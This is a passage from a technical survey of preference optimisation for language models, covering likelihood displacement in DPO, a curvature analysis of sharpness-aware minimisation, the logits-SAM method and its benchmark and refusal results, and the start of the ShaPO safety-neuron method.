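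### When the preferred response falls

A small gradient step on one pair moves the weights along $\nabla\log\pi(y_w) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l)$, where $\pi$ is the model being trained. The preferred response's log-probability then changes in proportion to

$$\|\nabla\log\pi(y_w)\|^2 - \langle\nabla\log\pi(y_w),\, \nabla\log\pi(y_l)\rangle$$

A small gradient step that widens the margin lowers the log-probability of the preferred response whenever the inner product of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probability gradients exceeds the squared length of the preferred gradient. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this gradient entanglement. Suppose the preferred gradient has length 3, the rejected gradient has length 6, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. The inner product is 10.8, so the preferred log-probability changes in proportion to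 $9 - 10.8 = -1.8$ and the rejected one in proportion to $10.8 - 36 = -25.2$. Both fall, but the gap widens because the rejected one falls further. The paper suggests weighting the two terms by the ratio of the gradient lengths. In this example, that means doubling the weight on the preferred term, which would make the preferred log-probability rise while the rejected one still fell.

The condition identifies when displacement happens, but it doesn't explain why the two gradients overlap so much. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several proposed reasons, including the initial supervised fine-tuning, limited model capacity, similarity between the two responses, and squeezing. The theory is most detailed for the last two.

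### Squeezing probability into the likeliest answer

A language model turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides each result by their sum. Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and training pushes the second one down. The gradient step lowers the second token's logit and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the first token's logit rises seven times as much as the third's. After a step of size 0.5, the probabilities are 0.806, 0.109 and 0.085. The third token has lost 15% of its probability even though its logit rose, because the first token's logit rose much more.

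Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, proved part of this for a classifier with a softmax output and fixed input features. In that setting, the rejected class always loses probability, and the most likely of the other classes always gains some. They also say that squeezing tends to be stronger when the distribution is already peaked, and when the rejected class is already unlikely. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04, for example, the same step on the second token would make the third lose 35% of its probability.

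Both conditions are common in DPO. Pretrained models usually concentrate their probability on a few tokens, and the preference pairs often contain text from people or other models that the model being trained would rarely generate. If a preferred response is also unlikely, it can lose probability to responses that were already likely.

Ren and Sutherland looked for this effect in Pythia and Qwen models trained on 5,000 preference pairs. Every response they tracked became less likely during DPO, including paraphrases of the preferred response. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the model's top choice at each token position in the preferred responses. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. Those top choices need not form a good or even coherent answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability may explain why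 models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the later falls in probability steeper, as the theory predicts for a more peaked model. As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland tried supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. The probabilities of other responses then fell more slowly. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with the ordinary pipeline before DPO and 69% after four epochs of DPO. With Claude as the judge, it won 60% after four epochs.

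### Displacement between similar responses

Razin and colleagues found displacement in an even simpler setting, with one prompt and one-token responses. They trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" when asked whether it agreed with a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" reduced the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that became more likely.

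One explanation for the falling probability of preferred answers depends on the hidden state, the vector that the network passes to its output layer. Each token has a row in the output matrix, and its logit is the inner product of that row with the hidden state. DPO moves the hidden state along the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' rows. If the two tokens have similar meanings, subtracting one row from the other can remove much of what they share, and the remaining direction may point towards a token with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

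For longer responses, Razin and colleagues summarise the overlap in a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With $S_w$ and $S_l$ for the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and rejected responses,

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \|S_w\|^2$$

The CHES score has the same form as the gradient condition with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts a fall in the preferred response's probability. To test this, models were trained on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, with the groups chosen at five CHES percentiles. Ranking the groups by score exactly matched ranking them by how far the probability of the preferred responses fell, and in the low-scoring groups that probability rose. Edit distance, a simpler measure of how much two texts differ, didn't predict the falls.

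The effect can damage safety training. To train models to refuse unsafe prompts, Razin and colleagues built preference pairs from the models' own answers, with refusals preferred. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs contained two similar responses. DPO lowered the refusal rate on those prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

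Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the loss and raised refusals. Adding a supervised term on the preferred response also prevented the loss but raised refusals less. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used a similar term, and the reward implied by the model's probabilities stayed between −0.072 and 0.052 for preferred responses while falling to −14.2 for rejected ones. That study didn't test whether displacement would occur without the term. Filtering and the supervised term are both alternatives to SAM, since they address the same effect without a perturbation.

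### SAM in logit space

Luo and colleagues take over Ren and Sutherland's classifier and add SAM. The features $\phi$, which play the part of the hidden state, stay fixed, and training changes only the output matrix $W$. The logits are $z = W\phi$, the probabilities are $p = \mathrm{softmax}(z)$, and the loss for a labelled class is minus its log-probability. With $y$ for the vector that has a 1 in the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, the gradient with respect to the logits is the residual:

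$$g = p - y$$

A positive learning rate $\eta$ represents training on the preferred response and makes the labelled class more likely, while a negative $\eta$ represents training on the rejected response and makes that class less likely.

The second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is the logit Hessian,

$$H = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$$

It is also the derivative of the probabilities with respect to the logits, so a direction of high curvature is one in which a small change to the logits moves a lot of probability.

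SAM's effect follows in three steps. Let $\mu = \|\phi\|^2$. The gradient with respect to $W$ is $g\phi^{\top}$, with length $\|g\|\sqrt{\mu}$, so a normalised perturbation of $W$ shifts the logits by

$$\tilde\rho\, g, \qquad \tilde\rho = \frac{\rho\sqrt{\mu}}{\|g\|}$$

At the shifted logits, the residual is approximately $g + \tilde\rho Hg$. Applying this second-pass gradient to the original weights changes the logits to

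$$z' \approx z - \eta\mu\,(g + \tilde\rho Hg)$$

Plain gradient descent has only the first term in the bracket, and $\tilde\rho Hg$ is SAM's correction. Since a small change in the logits changes the residual by $H$ times that change, the new residual is

$$g' \approx \big(I - \eta\mu H - \eta\mu\tilde\rho H^2\big)\,g$$

$H$ is symmetric, so the residual splits into independent components along its eigenvectors. If $e_k$ is the component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, one step gives

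$$e_k' \approx \big(1 - \eta\mu\,[\lambda_k + \tilde\rho\lambda_k^2]\big)\,e_k$$

Every component shrinks when $\eta$ is positive and grows when $\eta$ is negative, in both cases fastest where $\lambda_k$ is large. Luo and colleagues use this to connect squeezing to curvature, since a push against the rejected class enlarges the residual most in the directions where changes to the logits move the most probability.

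SAM adds a term in $\lambda_k^2$, which matters more in high-curvature directions. When the step is negative, a positive $\tilde\rho$ speeds up the growth and a negative one slows it. When the step is positive, a positive $\tilde\rho$ speeds up the shrinking, which helps the preferred class. So in this notation, $\rho$ should have the same sign as the learning rate.

### A three-class example

The three tokens from earlier, with $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and the second one rejected, show the size of these effects. The residual is $g = (0.7, -0.8, 0.1)$ and the correction vector is $Hg = (0.252, -0.228, -0.024)$. With $|\eta|\mu = 0.5$ and $|\tilde\rho| = 0.5$, one negative step gives:

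| Update | First token | Rejected token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Plain descent | 0.806 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| SAM, negative ρ | 0.790 | 0.120 | 0.090 |
| SAM, positive ρ | 0.821 | 0.098 | 0.081 |
| Plain descent, step reduced to 0.42 | 0.792 | 0.120 | 0.088 |

The two non-zero eigenvalues of $H$ are 0.334 and 0.126. The eigenvector for the larger one is $(0.78, -0.60, -0.17)$, so moving the logits along it raises the first token's logit and lowers the other two, which is the squeezing pattern. Plain descent makes the residual grow by 16.7% along this direction and by 6.3% along the other eigenvector. SAM with a negative $\rho$ reduces the growth to 13.9% and 5.9%.

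A negative $\rho$ helps because it moves the logits to a point where the rejected token has a probability of 0.34 instead of 0.20 and the first token has 0.56 instead of 0.70. The gradient there pushes the rejected token down less and the first token up less. Using the exact gradient at that point instead of the approximation changes the result only slightly, to (0.788, 0.122, 0.090).

If the third token is the preferred response, SAM also improves its positive step. From the same starting probabilities, a plain step of 0.5 raises the token's probability from 0.100 to 0.189, and a SAM step with $\tilde\rho = 0.5$ raises it to 0.199.

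In the last row of the table, shrinking the plain step by 16% reproduces most of SAM's effect, including about 60% of the benefit to the third token. On the preferred response, SAM acts like a step about 9% larger. Much of SAM's effect here therefore resembles that of a DPO loss with less weight on the rejected response relative to the preferred one, so a simple reweighting of that kind would be a useful baseline for interpreting such results.

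### Why the code uses a positive radius

For the rejected response, ordinary DPO code reverses the objective and minimises $\log p_y$ with a positive learning rate, instead of using a negative one. The gradient of this reversed objective is $-g$. Using it with a positive $\rho$ and a positive learning rate gives the same perturbation and update as using $g$ with both negative. Luo and colleagues prove this equivalence and use a positive $\rho$ in all their DPO training.

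This agrees with the usual meaning of a worst case. When training tries to make a response unlikely, the most harmful nearby weights are those that make it more likely, and the DPO gradient already points toward them. A developer who applied the sign rule literally and set a negative radius in the code would get the wrong perturbation for both responses, and the rejected one would behave as in the positive-$\rho$ row of the table.

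### Tracked probabilities in trained models

Luo and colleagues first tested the rule on a three-class problem with 1,000-dimensional inputs. They trained on class 0 for ten epochs to imitate supervised fine-tuning, then switched the label to class 1 and made the learning rate negative. With plain descent, class 0 gained probability while classes 1 and 2 lost it. A positive $\rho$ made this effect worse, and a negative $\rho$ reduced it.

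Luo and colleagues then tracked two language models during DPO training: GPT-2 on WebGPT Comparisons, a set of human comparisons of answers to questions, and Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR. For each model, they plotted the log-probabilities of the preferred response, the rejected response and the model's most confident response. SAM raised the preferred response's probability, slowed the fall in the rejected response's probability, and stopped the most confident response's probability from growing. These changes match the theory, but the paper shows them only as curves, without numerical values.

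The slower fall in the rejected response's probability is weak evidence for the curvature explanation, because any weaker downward push would also slow it. The rise in the preferred response's probability is more informative, but timing could account for some of it. Ren and Sutherland found that this probability first rises during DPO and later falls, so a run that learns more slowly could still be in the rising phase after an ordinary run has left it. Comparing the runs at equal margins instead of equal step counts would separate the effect of curvature from that of timing.

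### How far the argument reaches

Luo and colleagues derive their equations for a single step of plain gradient descent, with a perturbation radius that shrinks with the learning rate. The error in the equations grows with the square of the learning rate. But they train their language models with AdamW for many steps and update every layer, so the theory can help identify what to look for in these runs without guaranteeing the outcome.

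Within the one-step model, they prove two inequalities for a small enough step. With the correct sign, SAM gives the most confident incorrect class less probability than plain descent, and the labelled class more. The proof of the second inequality assumes that these two classes together hold nearly all the probability, and its constants require more than 99%. In the three-class example the two classes hold only 90%, yet the second inequality is still true. The assumption appears to come from the method of proof. To first order, the correction changes the labelled class's log-probability by $|\eta\mu\tilde\rho|\,g^{\top}Hg$, which is positive for any softmax distribution.

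Neither inequality covers a preferred response that loses probability because of a push on the rejected one, although that is the case that matters for displacement. A short calculation shows that SAM helps there too. Let $C = \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the rejected class's probability. To first order, a plain negative step lowers another class $i$ exactly when $p_i < C$. SAM's correction then adds

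$$|\eta\mu\tilde\rho|\,\big[\,p^{\top}Hg + p_i(C - p_i)\,\big]$$

to that class's log-probability. The first term in the bracket equals $p_yC$ plus the variance of the values $p_j$ when each has probability $p_j$, so neither term is negative and the second is positive. Any class that plain descent would squeeze therefore loses less with correctly signed SAM.

According to the one-step theory, SAM helps least when squeezing does the most damage. As the distribution becomes more peaked, squeezing gets stronger, but SAM's correction depends on $H$, which shrinks. For the peaked distribution of 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04, the largest eigenvalue of $H$ is only 0.08. With $\tilde\rho = -0.5$, the third token loses 34% of its probability instead of 35%. SAM prevents only 4% of that token's loss here, compared with about 29% in the first example.

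A further difficulty comes from treating the two responses separately. Practical SAM computes one perturbation from the combined DPO gradient, and some of the curvature in the theory then cancels. Suppose both responses are single tokens after the same prompt. The difference between their log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, because the softmax's normalising term is the same for both:

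$$\log p_w - \log p_l = z_w - z_l$$

With fixed features, a DPO step on this pair raises one logit, lowers the other and leaves the rest unchanged, so the preferred token always gains probability. The gap is also linear in the output weights, so SAM changes only the pair's weight, not the gradient's direction. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the upward push cancels squeezing when the two responses share a context.

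The "No" and "Never" experiment has this form, so its displacement must come from changes in the hidden state, which the fixed-feature model holds constant. Luo and colleagues' theory therefore doesn't explain the clearest published example of catastrophic displacement, and it gives no reason to expect that perturbing the output layer would prevent it.

The theory is more plausible for longer responses. After the first token at which two responses differ, the model predicts each response's next token from a different context, so the normalising terms no longer cancel. If the hidden states in different contexts were orthogonal, the combined perturbation would make each preferred token less likely and each rejected token more likely, as the sign rule requires. But all the tokens would share a single radius. In a pair with 200 tokens and gradients of equal size, each token's logits would move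 only about one fourteenth as far as they would if that token had the whole radius. Hidden states are also not orthogonal in practice. Razin and colleagues found that more than 99% of the inner products between hidden states of preferred and rejected responses were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a perturbation for one token also affects others.

The radius is also much smaller than in the worked example. For DPO on Pythia-2.8B, Luo and colleagues use $\rho = 10^{-4}$ in their main experiments. If a hidden state had length 100 and the residual had length 1, $\tilde\rho$ would be 0.01, even if a single token used the whole radius. Eigenvalues of $H$ never exceed 0.5, so SAM would change the residual's growth rate by at most 0.5%, compared with 17% in the three-class example. A correction that small would hardly be visible in the tracked curves. Either the runs behind those curves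 used a much larger radius, or SAM affects real models through something the one-step theory leaves out.

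## Perturbing only the output layer

In the one-step theory, only the output matrix changes. Luo and colleagues base a training method, logits-SAM, on this theory. It perturbs only the output matrix but still updates every layer. That matrix holds 4.64% of the weights in Pythia-2.8B and 1.81% in Mistral-7B, so finding the perturbation adds little computation. All of their benchmark results come from logits-SAM, not from the version of SAM that perturbs every weight.

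### The logits-SAM step

With $W$ for the output matrix and $\theta$ now for all the other weights, the objective for a preference pair is

$$\min_{W,\,\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(W,\theta)}{\|\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(W,\theta)\|},\; \theta\right)$$

One training step looks like this:

```
given: output matrix W, other weights θ, radius ρ, AdamW

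for each batch of pairs:

    H = last hidden states for both responses     # one full forward pass
    loss1 = DPO loss from the logits H·Wᵀ

    G = gradient of loss1 for W alone             # goes no deeper than W
    E = ρ · G / ‖G‖                               # a constant from here on

    loss2 = DPO loss from the logits H·(W + E)ᵀ   # reuses H
    backpropagate loss2 through W and θ           # one full backward pass
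    AdamW step on W and θ
```

The saving comes from reusing the hidden states. They don't change when the output matrix does, so the model runs the text through its many lower layers only once. The gradient $G$ also has a simple form. With $h_t$ for the hidden state at position $t$ and $g_t$ for the residual there, a single pair gives

$$G = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{t\in y_w} g_t h_t^{\top} - \sum_{t\in y_l} g_t h_t^{\top}\right]$$

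Every term in this formula is available once the first loss is known. The perturbation changes the logits at each position from $Wh_t$ to $Wh_t + Eh_t$.

Although the lower layers keep their original weights, the perturbation affects how they learn. For a token in the preferred response, the gradient that reaches the hidden state is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t} = \beta\,\sigma(-m')\,(W+E)^{\top} g_t'$$

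where $m'$ and $g_t'$ are the margin and residual at the shifted logits. The pair's weight, the residual and the matrix that carries the residual back have all changed. A rejected token gets the same expression with a minus sign.

Perturbing only the output layer prevents several common SAM errors. The code never overwrites the weights, so it can't fail to restore them, and both losses use the same hidden states and therefore the same dropout pattern. The code must still clear any gradients left by the first loss and treat $E$ as a constant to avoid differentiating through the perturbation.

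Rounding is a more serious problem here than in full SAM. The output matrix of Pythia-2.8B has about 129 million entries, so a perturbation of length $10^{-4}$, the radius for DPO on that model, changes a typical entry by about $10^{-8}$. Adding that to a bfloat16 matrix changes almost nothing. Even in 32-bit format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about $2\times10^{-9}$ apart, so the sum keeps only a coarse version of the perturbation. A developer can avoid this problem by computing the perturbation's contribution to the logits, $Eh_t$, separately in 32-bit precision and adding it to 32-bit logits, since the output layer is linear.

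### Tied embeddings

Some models use one matrix both to turn input tokens into vectors and to produce the logits. Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B have separate matrices, but Gemma-2B, which Luo and colleagues use for their safety test, ties the two. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the shared matrix holds about a fifth of the model's parameters. Luo and colleagues' pseudocode takes `lm_head.weight` as $W$, with no mention of tying.

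Because the method reuses $H$, the perturbation affects the shared matrix only in its output role, but $G$ depends on how the code computes it. If the code holds the hidden states fixed while differentiating, $G$ follows the formula above. If it uses automatic differentiation to compute the full gradient with respect to the shared parameter, $G$ also includes the matrix's effect through the input embeddings. That takes a backward pass through the whole network, which removes much of the speed advantage, and the perturbation no longer points in the worst direction for the output layer. Luo and colleagues describe computing the perturbation manually from the last hidden states and the output matrix, which fits the version with fixed hidden states. In a tied model, explicitly detaching the hidden states when computing $G$ keeps the effect through the input embeddings out of the gradient.

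### Win rates on dialogue, summaries and instructions

The main experiments compare DPO, SLiC-HF and CPO, each with and without logits-SAM. SLiC-HF uses a hinge loss that stops widening the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses once it reaches a set size, and adds a supervised term on the preferred response. CPO removes the reference model from DPO and adds a similar supervised term.

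Luo and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH and TL;DR, starting each time from a model with one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset. They used GPT-5-mini to compare the trained model's answers with those of the starting model and with the dataset's preferred responses. They also trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, starting from a version fine-tuned on general chat, and tested it on three instruction-following benchmarks with GPT-4 models as judges. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 single-turn instructions and reports win rates with and without a correction for answer length. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts, and MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions scored from 1 to 10.

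Each cell gives the result without logits-SAM and then with it. All figures except the MT-Bench scores are win rates in per cent.

| Test | DPO | SLiC-HF | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH, against starting model | 70.52 → 72.28 | 65.27 → 71.87 | 66.60 → 70.24 |
| HH, against preferred responses | 56.35 → 60.51 | 54.72 → 62.21 | 58.19 → 59.90 |
| TL;DR, against starting model | 84.21 → 89.58 | 91.88 → 94.40 | 90.99 → 93.29 |
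| TL;DR, against preferred responses | 34.78 → 36.57 | 31.36 → 32.80 | 39.38 → 45.41 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 13.08 → 13.90 | 8.92 → 10.63 | 8.97 → 13.32 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 10.96 → 11.62 | 8.97 → 9.23 | 8.13 → 11.78 |
| Arena-Hard | 19.0 → 23.1 | 19.1 → 21.1 | 19.2 → 21.4 |
| MT-Bench score | 5.49 → 5.79 | 5.05 → 5.22 | 5.22 → 5.49 |

All 24 comparisons favour logits-SAM, but they come from nine pairs of trained models. Results from the same model tend to rise or fall together, so the 24 comparisons are not independent.

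The size of the gains is less certain than their direction. If each Arena-Hard prompt were a win or loss, DPO's 4.1-point gain would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, or somewhat less because both models answered the same prompts. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, DPO's 0.82-point gain is well within sampling error, while CPO's 4.35-point gain is not. These calculations exclude variation between training runs with different random seeds.

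Tuning also favours logits-SAM. Each base loss used the same settings with and without logits-SAM, but logits-SAM had one more setting to tune, the radius, chosen from three values. For DPO on Pythia-2.8B, the table shows the highest win rates from the sweep over the radius, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

The UltraFeedback runs provide evidence that depends less on judges. Luo and colleagues plotted DPO's loss on training pairs and on held-out pairs. With logits-SAM, the training loss stayed close to that of the ordinary run, but the held-out loss was lower and the model ordered more of the held-out pairs correctly. This was true at all three radii, so a lucky choice of radius is a less likely explanation.

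SLiC-HF and CPO already include a supervised term that directly raises the preferred response's probability, so displacement should be a smaller problem for them than for DPO. If logits-SAM helped mainly by limiting displacement, it should help these two less. Yet the largest gain against the preferred responses on HH was for SLiC-HF, at 7.5 points, and the largest on TL;DR was for CPO, at 6.0 points. Either the supervised term left plenty of displacement, or logits-SAM also improves something else. Tracking response probabilities during the SLiC-HF and CPO runs would help to separate these explanations.

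The tables have no results for full SAM, which ran out of memory on Pythia-2.8B in the authors' setup. It's therefore unknown whether perturbing the lower layers as well would improve the results, and by how much. The tracked-probability curves for that model are labeled "SAM" but, given the memory limit, may well come from logits-SAM.

### Refusals and CHES filtering

Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment is a more direct test of displacement because the lost probability had visible consequences. Luo and colleagues used the same setup with Gemma-2B-IT, trained for one epoch with DPO, and compared logits-SAM with CHES filtering. They measured refusals on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests.

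CHES filtering removes pairs likely to cause displacement before training starts. A developer runs both responses through the initial model, averages the hidden states over each response, and computes the length-adjusted score

$$\langle \bar h_w, \bar h_l\rangle - \|\bar h_w\|^2$$

where $\bar h_w$ and $\bar h_l$ are the two averages. Suppose they have lengths 10 and 12. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, the score is $108 - 100 = 8$, a warning that training may push the preferred response down. If the cosine is 0.5, the score is $60 - 100 = -40$ and the pair is safer to keep. The developer then ranks the pairs and drops those with the highest scores. No gradients are necessary, and training itself doesn't change. The price is data: Razin and colleagues kept only 5% of the pairs, while Luo and colleagues filtered out half.

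The reported percentages correspond to whole numbers of refusals out of 370 training prompts and 65 test prompts:

| Model | Refusals, training prompts | Refusals, test prompts | Test count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 80.5% | 72.3% | 47 |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% | 46 |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% | 49 |
| DPO with CHES filtering | 84.6% | 78.5% | 51 |
| DPO with both | 93.2% | 87.7% | 57 |

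On the test prompts, DPO alone reduced the model's refusals by one, and logits-SAM produced three more refusals than DPO. Differences that small could easily be chance. The gains from adding logits-SAM to filtering are more convincing, with six more refusals on the test prompts and 32 more on the training prompts. The gain on the training prompts is nearly four standard errors, counting only the variation between prompts.

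DPO lowered refusals on the training prompts by 3.5 points here, compared with nearly 26 for the same model in the original experiment. Logits-SAM therefore undid a mild case of displacement, and the test doesn't establish whether it could prevent a severe one. CHES filtering on its own did better in this comparison, and Razin and colleagues had already shown that it worked in the severe case.

The two methods may work well together because they address different causes. Filtering removes pairs whose hidden states overlap heavily. The fixed-feature theory predicts that SAM has the least effect on those pairs, and the remaining pairs are closer to the theory's assumptions. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results on the training prompts, where logits-SAM added 32 refusals after filtering and 16 without it. The experiment counted only refusals of unsafe requests,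 so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

### Two ways for SAM to change a gradient

Two earlier studies give a reason to doubt that the output layer is the right place to perturb. Both start from the chain rule. With $r$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, and $J$ for the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, the gradient is

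$$\nabla L = J^{\top} r$$

SAM evaluates both factors at the perturbed weights. An experimenter can find out which factor matters by perturbing only one of them.

Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, did this for image classification. They began with linear models, where the Jacobian is the input, so SAM can act only through $r$. On synthetic data with 40% of the labels flipped, SAM reached a higher test accuracy than ordinary training before overfitting set in, and larger radii helped more. They prove that SAM raises the relative weight of examples the model already fits, as in the earlier calculation for DPO pairs. The model fits clean examples first, so they keep their influence for longer.

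The explanation fell apart in deeper networks. Baek and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong and recorded the best test accuracy during training:

| Method | Factor perturbed | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | neither | 52.48% |
| L-SAM | $r$ only | 54.13% |
| J-SAM | $J$ only | 69.17% |
| SAM, one perturbation per example | both | 69.47% |

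The reweighting of clean examples still occurred in the network, but removing it made almost no difference. Perturbing the Jacobian alone gave nearly the full gain. However, L-SAM used the radius that worked best for SAM, 0.01, and might have done better with a larger one.

For a network with two linear layers, Baek and colleagues show that J-SAM approximates ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the last layer's weights and of the activations that feed into it. Adding such penalties to ordinary training of the ResNet-18 raised its accuracy to 60.8%, an improvement about half as large as SAM's. They conclude that SAM's resistance to label noise may come from how training proceeds rather than from the flatness of the final solution, though the question is still open. *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels Through Gradient Down-weighting* (Luong, Nguyen-Quang and colleagues,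 2026) gives a complementary explanation at the level of individual weights, in which SAM reduces the influence of noisy gradients where they dominate.

Singh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about language models. They traced SAM's poor results in pretraining on C4, a large collection of web text, to the perturbation's effect on $r$. Their alternative, Functional-SAM, takes $r$ from the original weights and $J$ from the perturbed ones, so, like J-SAM, it perturbs only $J$. It improved generalisation where plain SAM had failed. They note that other domains may need the opposite emphasis, which they call "Logit-SAM".

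### Whether the objection applies to logits-SAM

L-SAM and logits-SAM are different methods despite their similar names. L-SAM computes $r$ with every weight perturbed, then backpropagates it through the original network. Logits-SAM perturbs only the output matrix, but backpropagates $r$ through that perturbed matrix, using the factor $(W+E)^{\top}$. This factor is part of the Jacobian for the lower layers, so logits-SAM changes part of the Jacobian as well as $r$.

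The two-layer network makes it possible to work out which part. Let the output be $f = \langle v, h\rangle$ with $h = Ax$, and let the label $t$ be $1$ or $-1$. SAM's perturbation moves $v$ by a multiple of $-t\,h$. This changes the descent step for the first layer from a multiple of $t\,v\,x^{\top}$ to a multiple of

$$\left(t\,v - c\,h\right)x^{\top}, \qquad c > 0$$

The extra term, which shrinks the activations, comes entirely from perturbing the last layer, so logits-SAM keeps it. Logits-SAM loses only the matching penalty on $v$, which comes from perturbing the first layer. In this simple network, the poor result for L-SAM therefore doesn't carry over to logits-SAM, which retains one of the two penalties that Baek and colleagues found useful. The benefit may be smaller in a language model, where a normalisation layer just before the output matrix largely fixes the length of the hidden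 states.

DPO's negative updates are another reason to treat this case differently from classification and pretraining, which have no such updates. A negative update enlarges the residual instead of shrinking it. In the three-token example, lowering the second token's probability from 0.2 to 0.109 lengthened the residual from 1.07 to 1.20, while raising the third token's probability by a plain step would have shortened its residual from 1.16 to 1.03. Squeezing happens in the softmax, between the logits and the probabilities, and SAM can correct it there only through $r$. With fixed features the Jacobian is constant, so Functional-SAM would be identical to plain gradient descent and couldn't reduce squeezing.

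But because the path through $r$ is the only one in the fixed-feature theory, the theory can't show that this path matters more. Baek and colleagues faced the same limitation when they proved that SAM helps through $r$ in linear models. The predicted reweighting did appear in real networks, but it contributed little to the gain. The clearest example of catastrophic displacement, "No" against "Never", also depends on changes in the hidden state, which a perturbation of the lower layers might affect more. Preference data also contains mislabelled pairs, and for label noise the evidence suggests that the path through the Jacobian matters more.

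At this small radius, the perturbation doesn't alter squeezing much at a single token, but its effect on the gap adds up over tokens. With $\rho = 10^{-4}$ and hidden states of length 100, as before, the gap between two 200-token responses could fall by up to 0.28 if the tokens' contributions to $G$ were orthogonal, and by up to 5.7 if they all pointed the same way. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin could fall by at most 0.03 and 0.57, respectively. The main effect of logits-SAM on Pythia-2.8B might therefore be to reweight the pairs, which has little to do with curvature in the softmax. Logging the margin before and after the perturbation would measure this effect.

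If reweighting is important, it also matters whether the whole batch shares one perturbation or each pair has its own. Baek and colleagues found that in linear models a shared perturbation gave no gain over ordinary training. The logits-SAM objective has a separate perturbation for each pair, but the pseudocode computes a single one for the batch. Separate perturbations would require unusually little computation here, because code can compute $Eh_t$ from the residuals and the inner products between hidden states, without building a perturbed matrix for every pair. For 400 tokens in Pythia-2.8B, this takes less arithmetic than computing the ordinary logits.

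Negative updates make it reasonable to try the output layer first, but they don't show which path produces the gains. Luo and colleagues compare logits-SAM with the base losses and with CHES filtering, but not with L-SAM, Functional-SAM or full SAM. A small model such as Pythia-410M would be enough for the missing comparisons, with the probability of the preferred responses tracked in every run. Another variant, which needs only a minor code change, would compute the second loss with $W + E$ but send the gradient back to the lower layers through $W$. If the gains disappeared, they would depend on the part of the Jacobian that logits-SAM perturbs. If they remained, the changes to the residuals and pair weights would be enough to explain them.

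## Perturbing only neurons linked to safety

Logits-SAM perturbs only the output matrix, whereas ShaPO finds neurons linked to safety, perturbs only those, and then updates all the weights. To justify this selective perturbation, Yang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a small part of a language model governs its safety behaviour. They argue that flattening the loss in every direction would also constrain weights unrelated to safety, which would hurt the model on unfamiliar prompts.

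### Finding the neurons

Each layer of a transformer, the network design behind current language models, adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer contains a feed-forward block with thousands of neurons. An active neuron adds its own fixed vector, called a value vector, to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. If that vector points in a direction associated with unsafe text, the neuron makes the model more likely to produce such text.

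To find such a direction, Yang and colleagues train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the final layer's residual stream while the language model itself stays frozen. The labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a set of preference pairs whose responses also carry safety annotations. The probe learns one weight vector for safe responses and one for unsafe responses, and the difference between them is the probe direction $p$. Each value vector $v_j$ then gets a score:

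$$s_j = |\langle v_j, p\rangle|$$

Because of the absolute value, a neuron can rank highly for pushing towards either safe or unsafe responses. ShaPO keeps the top 1%. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, so this is about 4,600 value vectors. They contain about 19 million weights, or 0.2% of the model.

The paper's formula for this score is an inner product, which favours long value vectors, but its appendix describes a cosine similarity, which does not depend on length. Suppose $p$ has length 1, one value vector has length 2 and a cosine of 0.3 with $p$, and another has length 0.5 and a cosine of 0.8. The first vector has the higher inner product (0.6 against 0.4), but the second has the higher cosine. Anyone reproducing ShaPO should report which score they used.

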